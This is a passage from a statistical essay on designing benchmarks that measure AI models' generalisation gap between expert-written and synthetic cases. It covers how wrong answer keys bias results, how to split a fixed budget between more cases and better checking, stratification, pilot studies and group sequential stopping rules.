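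If the synthetic-style inputs have bad keys too, part of the bias cancels. With *p*ₛ and *p*ₑ for the true scores on the two sets, and *e*ₛ and *e*ₑ for their shares of bad keys, the measured gap is

$$(p_s - p_e) + e_e p_e - e_s p_s$$

If the synthetic and expert-written sets have the same share of wrong answer keys, the errors leave a zero gap at zero and shrink a real gap slightly. But the shares are unlikely to be equal, because the two kinds of key usually come from different processes. A generator that fills a template with a known label may rarely get the label wrong, while a lawyer who drafts a subtle clause may make a mistake in one case out of 20.

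Adding more cases reduces sampling error but leaves this bias unchanged. With 5% bad keys and a true score of 90%, the bias exceeds the standard error once the test has more than about 61 cases. Larger tests even make the wrong conclusion more likely, because they can detect the false gap more reliably. The table shows how often a test would report a significant gap for a model that truly scores 90% on both kinds of input, if the synthetic score is exact and has no key errors:

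| Independent cases | 2% bad keys | 5% bad keys | 10% bad keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 15% | 37% |
| 100 | 9% | 25% | 63% |
| 400 | 20% | 72% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 98% | over 99% |

The intended false-alarm rate is 5%. If a developer spent an extra $200,000 to go from 100 cases to 400 without improving the answer keys, the actual rate would rise from 25% to 72%.

Comparing two models on the same cases is much less sensitive to bad keys, because both models fail the affected cases, which then add nothing to the difference. With 5% bad keys, a true difference of ten points shrinks to 9.5, and the comparison needs about 5% more cases to keep the same power. If 42% of the keys rejected correct answers, the better model would still tend to score higher, but the comparison would need about 72% more cases. This probably explains why FrontierMath's ranking changed so little while the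 scores rose. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the scores are accurate enough to measure a gap.

Errors concentrated in one part of a test can also distort a comparison between its parts. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the old Tier 4's 48 private problems, with solutions. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. OpenAI's access should have raised the model's score on the 28, so it can't explain the difference. Epoch AI reported that the 30-point difference was not significant. An exact test gives a p-value of about 7%, although the usual formula for two separate sets puts the difference at 2.2 standard errors. The difference may be due to chance or to a larger share of wrong answer keys among the 28, because Epoch AI published these scores before the revision.

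### Scoring that accepts wrong answers

A short numerical answer rarely matches a wrong key by accident. In programming, however, a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests, and incomplete tests can accept bad code. If the scoring rejects a share *e* of correct answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, the measured score is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)f$$

When both shares are 5%, a model with a true score of 90% gets 86%, while a model with a true score of 50% still gets 50% because the errors cancel. A ten-point gap between two sets with the same faults would appear as nine points, even if the errors cancel in one of the two scores.

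Cognition argues that the tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used sets of programming tasks, make both kinds of mistake. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require an exact error message or function name. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty, which would lower a true score of 90% to about 75%.

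The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. If a test requires the function names used in the original solution, a model that has memorised that solution can pass, while a model that solves the task afresh may fail. Bad tests can therefore reward memorisation over the skill that a generalisation test should measure.

Part of FrontierCode's 40 hours went on preventing such mistakes. Each author tried to pass the scoring with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to check that the scoring accepted it. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random subset themselves.

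Cognition claims an 81% reduction in errors compared with SWE-bench Pro, but in one part of its announcement the figure refers to wrong solutions accepted, and in another to all misclassifications. The company makes a coding agent and ran the comparison itself, so its procedure is more useful to other developers than the percentage.

Some of this checking can be automated. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, had a model write tests for tasks reconstructed from developers' conversations with coding agents. Their software then ran the tests on versions of the code with deliberate faults and on solutions from a model that had not seen the tests. After revision based on these checks, the tests rejected fewer valid solutions, and their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of good and bad solutions classified correctly) rose by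 seven to nine points.

### Selecting bad keys by accident

Rewarding authors for cases that a model fails can fill a test with errors, because a wrong key makes even a perfect model fail. Suppose a share *e* of the drafts have bad keys, and the filtering model solves a share *p* of the sound ones. If the developer keeps only the cases that the model fails, the share of bad keys among them is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-p)}$$

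Discarding drafts that a model answers correctly removes sound cases but leaves those with bad answer keys, so bad keys can be much more common in the set that reviewers receive than in the original drafts. If 5% of drafts have bad keys and the model solves 20% of the sound ones, the share of bad keys rises only to about 6%. If the model solves 80%, the share rises to 21%, so the problem gets worse as models improve. Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of this kind before its two rounds of expert review, and FrontierMath's Tier 4 reward also gave authors an incentive to write questions that models fail.

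Such a filter also makes the expert cases harder than the synthetic ones, which can create a gap by itself, as may have happened with DROP. Authors should therefore earn the same fee whether or not a model solves their case.

### Rechecking the cases a model fails

A developer can save money by paying for a second solution only to the cases the model appears to fail. Suppose a test has 200 cases, 5% of them with wrong answer keys, and the model answers 90% of the cases correctly. It appears to fail 29, of which 20 are real errors and nine are correct answers marked wrong because of a bad key. If a new expert spends two hours on each case at $120 an hour, rechecking those 29 costs about $7,000, while rechecking all 200 would cost $48,000. The expert should solve each case before seeing the key or the model's answer, since a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive.

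Rechecking only failures can push the score too high, because it misses wrong answers that matched an incorrect answer key. Rechecking a random sample of the cases that the model passed shows how common these errors are. The synthetic-style inputs need the same checks, or the developer will have corrected only one of the two scores used to calculate the gap.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded problems with two of the Tier 4 questions. On a test with 48 private questions, two wrong answer keys can change a model's score by more than four percentage points. A developer who corrects a key should rescore every model and keep the old version of the test, so that a higher score isn't mistaken for an improvement in the model.

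## The cases compared, and how to divide a fixed budget

The studies of GSM1k, the seizure letters and JHealthBench-L each tested models on two sets of cases and compared the scores. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (Gan, Barlow and colleagues, 2026) describes the seizure letters. The JHealthBench-L study, by Hisada and colleagues, compared two Japanese versions of one benchmark, so it measured a shift in score rather than a generalisation gap, but the same statistics apply.

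| Project | Cases | Design | Minimum detectable gap for one model | Independence from the generator | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | 1,205 new problems, 1,319 old ones | Separate sets, matched for difficulty | About 4.5 points at a score of 80% | People wrote every problem without chatbots, after seeing examples from the old set | About $180,000 |
| Seizure letters | 300 real, 1,166 synthetic | Separate sets, not matched | About 6.5 points at a score of 85% | Clinicians wrote the real letters before the generator existed | About £300 for the synthetic letters |
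| JHealthBench-L | 79, each in two versions | Matched cases | 4.5 to 7.1 points, depending on the model | Low: specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria | About 860,000 yen in physicians' fees |

With 79 matched cases, JHealthBench-L is about as precise as the seizure test with 300, partly because each case score combines many verdicts. Its physicians cost only about $5,700, but a model drafted most of its text, so it would be a poor test of a model trained on that generator's output. GSM1k avoids this problem because people wrote all of it, but it cost about 30 times as much.

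The seizure letters look like the most independent test of the three, but they come from King's College Hospital, and Gan and colleagues made each of the generator's ten base letters by editing a real letter from the same hospital. The synthetic training data therefore already had some of that hospital's style and structure, and letters from another hospital might well show a larger gap.

The choice of prompt on GSM1k and the mix of labels in the seizure letters each changed some models' gaps by several points. Buying more cases would have fixed neither problem, so a developer has reason to consider other uses for the money.

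### Two ways to spend $30,000

The following budget is hypothetical. A developer has $30,000 for expert-written cases and two offers:

- Option A is 150 cases at $200 each, and 8% of them have bad answer keys.
- Option B is 75 cases at $400 each, and 2% of them have bad answer keys.

The calculation assumes that the synthetic set is large and its answer keys are correct, so the synthetic score is exact. It also assumes that wrong answer keys in the expert-written set only cause correct answers to be marked wrong, and that the model is as good at the cases with wrong keys as at the others. Finally, it assumes that the cases are unrelated and that the model answers each one once.

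If the model's true accuracy is 90% on both kinds of input, there is no gap. Option A still shows an average gap of 7.2 points, because 8% of the model's correct answers are marked wrong due to bad keys. The standard error is about 3.1 points, so the developer would declare a significant gap about 65% of the time. With option B, the false gap averages 1.8 points and is significant about 8% of the time.

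If the model's true accuracy on expert-written cases is 80%, there is a real gap of ten points. The *root-mean-square error* measures how far a typical result lies from the truth, and it combines the bias from bad keys with the sampling error:

$$\sqrt{(ep)^2 + \frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Here *e* is the share of bad keys, *p* is the true accuracy, *a* is the measured accuracy *p*(1 − *e*), and *n* is the number of cases. Option A has a bias of 6.4 points and a standard error of 3.6 points, which combine to a root-mean-square error of 7.3 points. Option B has half as many cases, which raises the standard error to 4.8 points, but its bias is only 1.6 points, so its root-mean-square error is lower, at 5.0 points.

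A significant result from option B is stronger evidence of a gap than one from option A. It multiplies the odds of a ten-point gap, relative to no gap, by about nine, compared with about 1.5 for option A. Option A detects the ten-point gap more than 99% of the time, and option B only 68% of the time, but option A also usually gives a significant result when there is no gap. Option B still falls short of the usual 80% power. Reaching 80% without help from the bias takes about 126 cases, or $50,000 at this price.

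### When more cases win

The comparison depends heavily on how bad the cheap cases are. The table keeps option B fixed and varies the error rate in the 150 cheap cases:

| Test | False gap when there is none | How often that gap is significant | Root-mean-square error with a true ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 cases, 2% bad keys | 1.8 points | 10% | 3.7 points |
| 150 cases, 4% bad keys | 3.6 points | 25% | 4.7 points |
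| 150 cases, 5% bad keys | 4.5 points | 35% | 5.3 points |
| 150 cases, 8% bad keys | 7.2 points | 65% | 7.3 points |
| 75 cases, 2% bad keys | 1.8 points | 8% | 5.0 points |

The 150 cheap cases give the better estimate of a ten-point gap if fewer than about 4.5% of their keys are bad, but to match option B's rate of false alarms, they can have only about 1.4% bad keys. So a developer who wants to know the size of a gap can tolerate more bad keys than one who will act on any significant result.

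Developers with larger budgets should also spend a larger share on the keys. A budget of $6,000 buys either 30 cheap cases (option A) or 15 expensive ones (option B). Sampling error dominates with so few cases, and option A is slightly better, with an error of 10.3 points compared with 10.7. The two options are equal at about $7,500. With $120,000, option A's error is still 6.6 points, while option B's falls to 2.9.

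Correlation between cases by the same author also weakens the argument for quantity. If ten authors share the work and this correlation is 0.05, option A's 150 cases provide about as much information as 88 unrelated cases, and option B's 75 provide about as much as 57. Option A therefore provides less than twice as much information as option B.

### A second reviewer or another case

A developer can also buy checking separately from the two packages above. Suppose a second expert charges $100 to solve a $200 case without seeing the key, and this catches three quarters of the bad keys. The budget then buys 100 checked cases instead of 150 unchecked ones, and the share of bad keys falls from 8% to 2%. If the true gap is ten points, the root-mean-square error falls from 7.3 points to 4.4.

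The check is worth its price only if the original keys contain enough mistakes and it catches enough of them. If only 2% of the keys are bad, the 150 unchecked cases have an error of 3.7 points and the 100 checked ones 4.0, so the extra 50 cases are the better purchase. The two errors are equal when about 3% of the keys are bad. If the check caught only one mistake in eight, as the early second reviews of FrontierMath seem to have done, the error would fall only from 7.3 points to 7.1.

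Checking only the cases that the model appears to fail costs even less. The developer could buy 130 cases for $26,000 and pay about $3,400 to check the roughly 34 apparent failures. If the check again catches three quarters of the bad keys, the root-mean-square error is about 3.9 points, the lowest of any plan so far. But every new model will fail some different cases, so the developer has to keep some money for checking those.

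In JHealthBench-L, two reviewers checked each case. They both passed the same 93.6% of the criteria and agreed on 93.7%, so they both flagged only about 0.1%. A single reviewer would have passed roughly half of the flagged criteria. A third reviewer might have found many more to flag, or many of the flags may have been matters of taste, since some concerned wording or the number of points.

Others were plainly errors. Hisada and colleagues traced about a third of the 67 flagged items to HealthBench itself, whose criteria physicians had written. One criterion took eight points off an answer for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. Elsewhere, the same advice about an antidepressant could gain seven points under one criterion and lose ten under another, because the criteria came from several physicians and nobody had reconciled them. Having more experts write an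 answer key does not make it more accurate unless someone then reads all of it.

The reviewers flagged 14.1% of the criteria where the specialist adapting the case had kept the plain translation, compared with 5.0% of those where the specialist had accepted the model's draft. Developers can use such records to focus later checks on the parts of a test with the most corrections.

### DAYJOB: 130 tasks and three layers of review

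Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, went much further towards quality. The team, at the data company Surge AI, had professionals build 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, each with a folder of realistic files. A professional would need an estimated 13.6 hours on average to do a healthcare task and 16.6 hours to do a finance task. Every task passed three layers of review, covering correctness, completeness and whether the files contain enough to solve it.

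The scoring rule makes that much review necessary. The median healthcare task has 47.5 criteria and the median finance task 57.5, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them, so one faulty criterion can fail a perfect answer. If each criterion independently had a 0.1% chance of rejecting correct work, about 5% of tasks would fail a correct answer. At 1%, the share would be 38% in healthcare and 44% in finance. A developer who writes long scoring guides and requires every criterion to be met needs far more accurate criteria than one who averages the scores across criteria.

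Requiring attempts to meet every criterion also leaves little room to measure a gap. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance, and 19 of the 30 model configurations scored below 5% in both. A low score on tasks this hard could mean that the model failed to generalise from its training data, or that the tasks are too hard for it. If an attempt needs to meet only 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5's scores rise to 62.4% and 58.3%. But all criteria count equally, so an attempt can pass without meeting the most important one. In one finance task, an answer could find a $25.7 million error in a fund's reports, fail to recommend holding the reports until someone corrects it, and still pass at 95%.

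The small number of tasks also limits comparisons between models. The top three models in finance are within 4.1 points of each other, but 80 tasks could, at best, reliably detect differences of about six points or more. That estimate assumes that all the variation in a paired comparison comes from differences between attempts at the same task, so that five attempts per task cut the variance by four fifths.

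Finley and colleagues give no price for writing a task. Writing a task probably takes at least as long as doing it, because the author has to work out the answer. At the $120 an hour assumed earlier for lawyers, that is $1,600 to $2,000 per task before any review, so the hypothetical $30,000 would buy 15 to 18 tasks. At a true accuracy of 80%, and with perfect keys, the standard error would be 9 to 10 points. That is worse than option A, even with option A's bad keys. DAYJOB's approach suits a company that wants to know whether models can do long professional tasks at all, but a developer who wants to measure a ten-point gap with $30,000 should spend much less on each task.

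### Repeated answers

Collecting several model answers per case is usually the cheapest way to gain precision. If half the variance in a score comes from variation between answers to the same case, as in Wang's fitted curve, collecting five answers per case instead of one cuts the variance by 40%. For option B's 75 cases, this improves precision as much as adding 50 cases, which would cost $20,000.

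Those answers can be expensive in DAYJOB, where each one is a long session in which the model opens files and writes documents. The average cost per attempt, excluding grading, ranged from $0.02 to $14.76, depending on the model and the field. Four extra attempts at each of 75 cases would cost about $4,400 at the highest average. Short answers cost very little, and so does automatic grading. One of the graders that Hisada and colleagues tried cost less than a tenth of a cent per verdict.

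Repeated answers don't reduce the error from bad keys, so they help option B more. With five answers per case, option B's root-mean-square error falls from 5.0 points to about 4.0, while option A's falls only from 7.3 to 7.0. For very little money, repeated answers reduce the imprecision that sometimes leads developers to reject a small, careful test.

### More authors or more cases from each

Recruiting an author costs something before the first case arrives. The developer has to find the person, sign a contract, explain the task and correct the first attempts. If this costs *C* per author, each case costs *c*, and *ρ* is the correlation between cases by the same author, survey statisticians have a standard formula for the best number of cases per author:

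$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{c} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With *C* at $600, *c* at $400 and *ρ* at 0.05, the answer is about five. The table shows what $30,000 buys on those assumptions:

| Authors | Cases | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 33 |
| 5 | 67 | 41 |
| 10 | 60 | 48 |
| 20 | 45 | 42 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |

Using three authors produces the most cases but almost the least information. The best number is around ten, but anything from five to 20 is reasonably close, so a rough guess at *ρ* is enough. If *ρ* is 0.2, 20 authors are better than ten, with an effective number of cases of 36 compared with 30. When in doubt, it makes sense to use more authors, because with only three or five the developer can barely estimate how much authors differ, which the calculation doesn't take into account.

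### Dividing the cases between strata

In *stratified* commissioning, the developer divides the work into types, or strata, decides in advance how many cases of each type to buy, and weights the results by how common each type is in real work. This prevents the developer from getting too many or too few hard cases by chance.

Suppose 60% of a legal department's clauses are routine, 30% are harder and 10% are unusual. The model judges 95% of the routine clauses correctly, 80% of the harder ones and 50% of the unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 86%. With *proportional allocation*, the developer buys test cases of each type in proportion to its share of the work. With *Neyman allocation*, the number of cases for each type is proportional to its share of the work multiplied by the standard deviation of the model's score on it, so types with more variable scores get more cases.

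| Allocation of 75 cases | Routine | Harder | Unusual | Equivalent number of random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 45 | 22 | 8 | 89 |
| Neyman | 33 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

At $400 a case, Neyman allocation is worth about $10,000 here, but it relies on a guess about how accurate the model will be on each type of case. If the model were 80% accurate on all three types, Neyman allocation would have about 11% more variance than a random sample of the same size, while proportional allocation would have no more variance than the random sample.

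*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) gives similar advice for computer vision, where the task is choosing which existing images to label. It recommends proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when predictions of the model's performance are well calibrated. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019) point out in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* that the variance within each stratum is usually unknown, and propose algorithms that estimate it during sampling. A developer can do a crude version of this by using proportional allocation for the first batch of cases they buy, then shifting the second batch towards the types with the most variable scores.

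Published savings can be much larger than in the legal example. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a method up to about nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the classifier made few errors. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs on which the classifier's error rate was about 19%, the method was about 1.6 times as efficient with 200 labels. Such methods choose among items that already exist, so they can use a prediction for each item. A developer who commissions new cases should expect a smaller gain, because a model can't make predictions about clauses the lawyer hasn't written yet.

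An uneven allocation can also waste a lot of effort. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, examined a leaderboard that averages scores over several equally weighted datasets. Going from 8,000 examples to the full 14,400 narrowed the confidence interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7, because the small, variable datasets contributed most of the uncertainty. The researchers conclude that benchmark builders should enlarge those datasets first.

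### What a pilot of 20 to 30 cases can tell

Developers often run a pilot to estimate the variance before they fix the size of the test, but a small pilot estimates it poorly. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the true variance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9 times the variance observed in a 25-case pilot. The range is 0.58 to 2.13 with 20 cases and 0.63 to 1.81 with 30. The required number of cases is proportional to the variance, so if a 25-case pilot suggests 100 cases, the test could need anywhere from 61 to 194. Planning for about a third more cases than a 25-case pilot suggests gives roughly an 80% chance of having enough.

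For right-or-wrong scores, running a pilot may give a worse estimate of the number of cases needed than running none. If the model gets 20 of 25 pilot cases right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 61% to 91%. Detecting a ten-point gap would take 187 cases at 61% accuracy and 64 at 91%. A developer whose model scores 90% on synthetic inputs can get a better estimate for free by assuming the ten-point gap they want to detect. Accuracy on the expert-written cases would then be 80%, and detecting the gap would take 126 cases.

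A pilot is more useful for finding out what the work involves, such as how many hours a case takes and whether the instructions make sense. It gives only a rough idea of the acceptance rate. If reviewers accept 14 of 25 drafts, the true rate could be between 37% and 73%. If each draft costs $400, an accepted case could cost between about $550 and $1,080.

A pilot of 25 cases is also a weak check on the keys. At option A's error rate of 8%, even someone who examined all 25 perfectly would find no bad keys about 12% of the time. Finding no bad keys in the pilot is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%.

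A pilot of 25 cases at $400 each uses a third of the $30,000, so the developer will want to count those cases in the final result. That is reasonable if the instructions don't change after the pilot. But when cases are scored right or wrong, anyone who knows the variance can work out the score, so the developer has already seen an early result. It is more honest to treat the pilot as the first stage of a two-stage test.

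### Buying cases in stages

A developer who tests for a gap after the first batch, and buys a second batch only if the result isn't significant, has two chances of a false alarm. With equal batches and the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors for both tests, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 8%. With five tests it is about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) shows the problem in simulated comparisons of robot controllers. A test designed for a single fixed-size sample exceeded its intended false-alarm rate when the researchers repeated it as data came in, but the sequential tests they tried did not.

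*Group sequential* designs, which are common in clinical trials, keep the overall rate at 5% by raising the threshold. Arviv and colleagues use Pocock's version, which has the same threshold at every look. For two looks it is 2.18 standard errors. The O'Brien–Fleming version has a very high threshold at the first look, 2.80, and an almost normal one at the second, 1.98. These are approximate figures for a test with 80% power to detect a fall from 90% to 80%:

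| Design | Maximum number of cases | Average if the gap is ten points | Average if there is no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| Pocock, two equal stages | 140 | 108 | 138 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, two equal stages | 128 | 114 | 128 |

At $400 a case, the Pocock design saves about $7,000 on average if the ten-point gap is real, but may cost $5,600 more if it isn't. It saves the most when the gap is large. With a true gap of 20 points, it would stop after the first 70 cases about 93% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming design saves less but adds almost nothing to the maximum cost, which suits a developer with a fixed budget.

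Arviv and colleagues report bigger savings, because they stopped early on tests that had thousands of examples. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the full benchmark. Across 1,000 pairs of models, their method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. But pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, also notes that the savings depend on difficulty.

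The developer can also stop early if a gap large enough to act on looks unlikely after the first batch. This can't add false alarms, but it reduces power somewhat. A test meant to rule out a gap above a set limit needs its own adjusted threshold at each look.

Group sequential designs assume that the cases are independent, that the test statistic is roughly normal, and that the developer fixes the maximum number of looks beforehand. The normal approximation is less reliable for a first batch of 30 or 40 cases, so an exact calculation is safer. *Anytime-valid* methods let the developer look at the results after every case and stop at any point. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents one that also doesn't require the auditor to choose the types of case in advance. This flexibility usually reduces statistical power, so there is little reason to use these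 methods when only two batches are planned.

The two batches must also come from the same population. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that stopping rules can fail if the order of the items is not random. Experts may well write their easiest cases first, which would make the first batch easier than the second and could hide a gap. To prevent this, the developer can have every author write cases for both batches, with the same mix of types in each.

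Changing the instructions between batches is a more serious problem. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) treats a benchmark with new items as a new target, and restarts the statistical test whenever the items change. A developer who learns from the first batch that the instructions were confusing should rewrite them, but analyse the second batch as a separate test.

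A stopping rule controls only false alarms caused by chance. If 8% of the keys are bad, as in option A, and there is no true gap, the Pocock design would have about a 28% chance of stopping after the first 70 cases and reporting a gap. The developer should have an expert check the model's apparent failures in each batch before applying the stopping rule.
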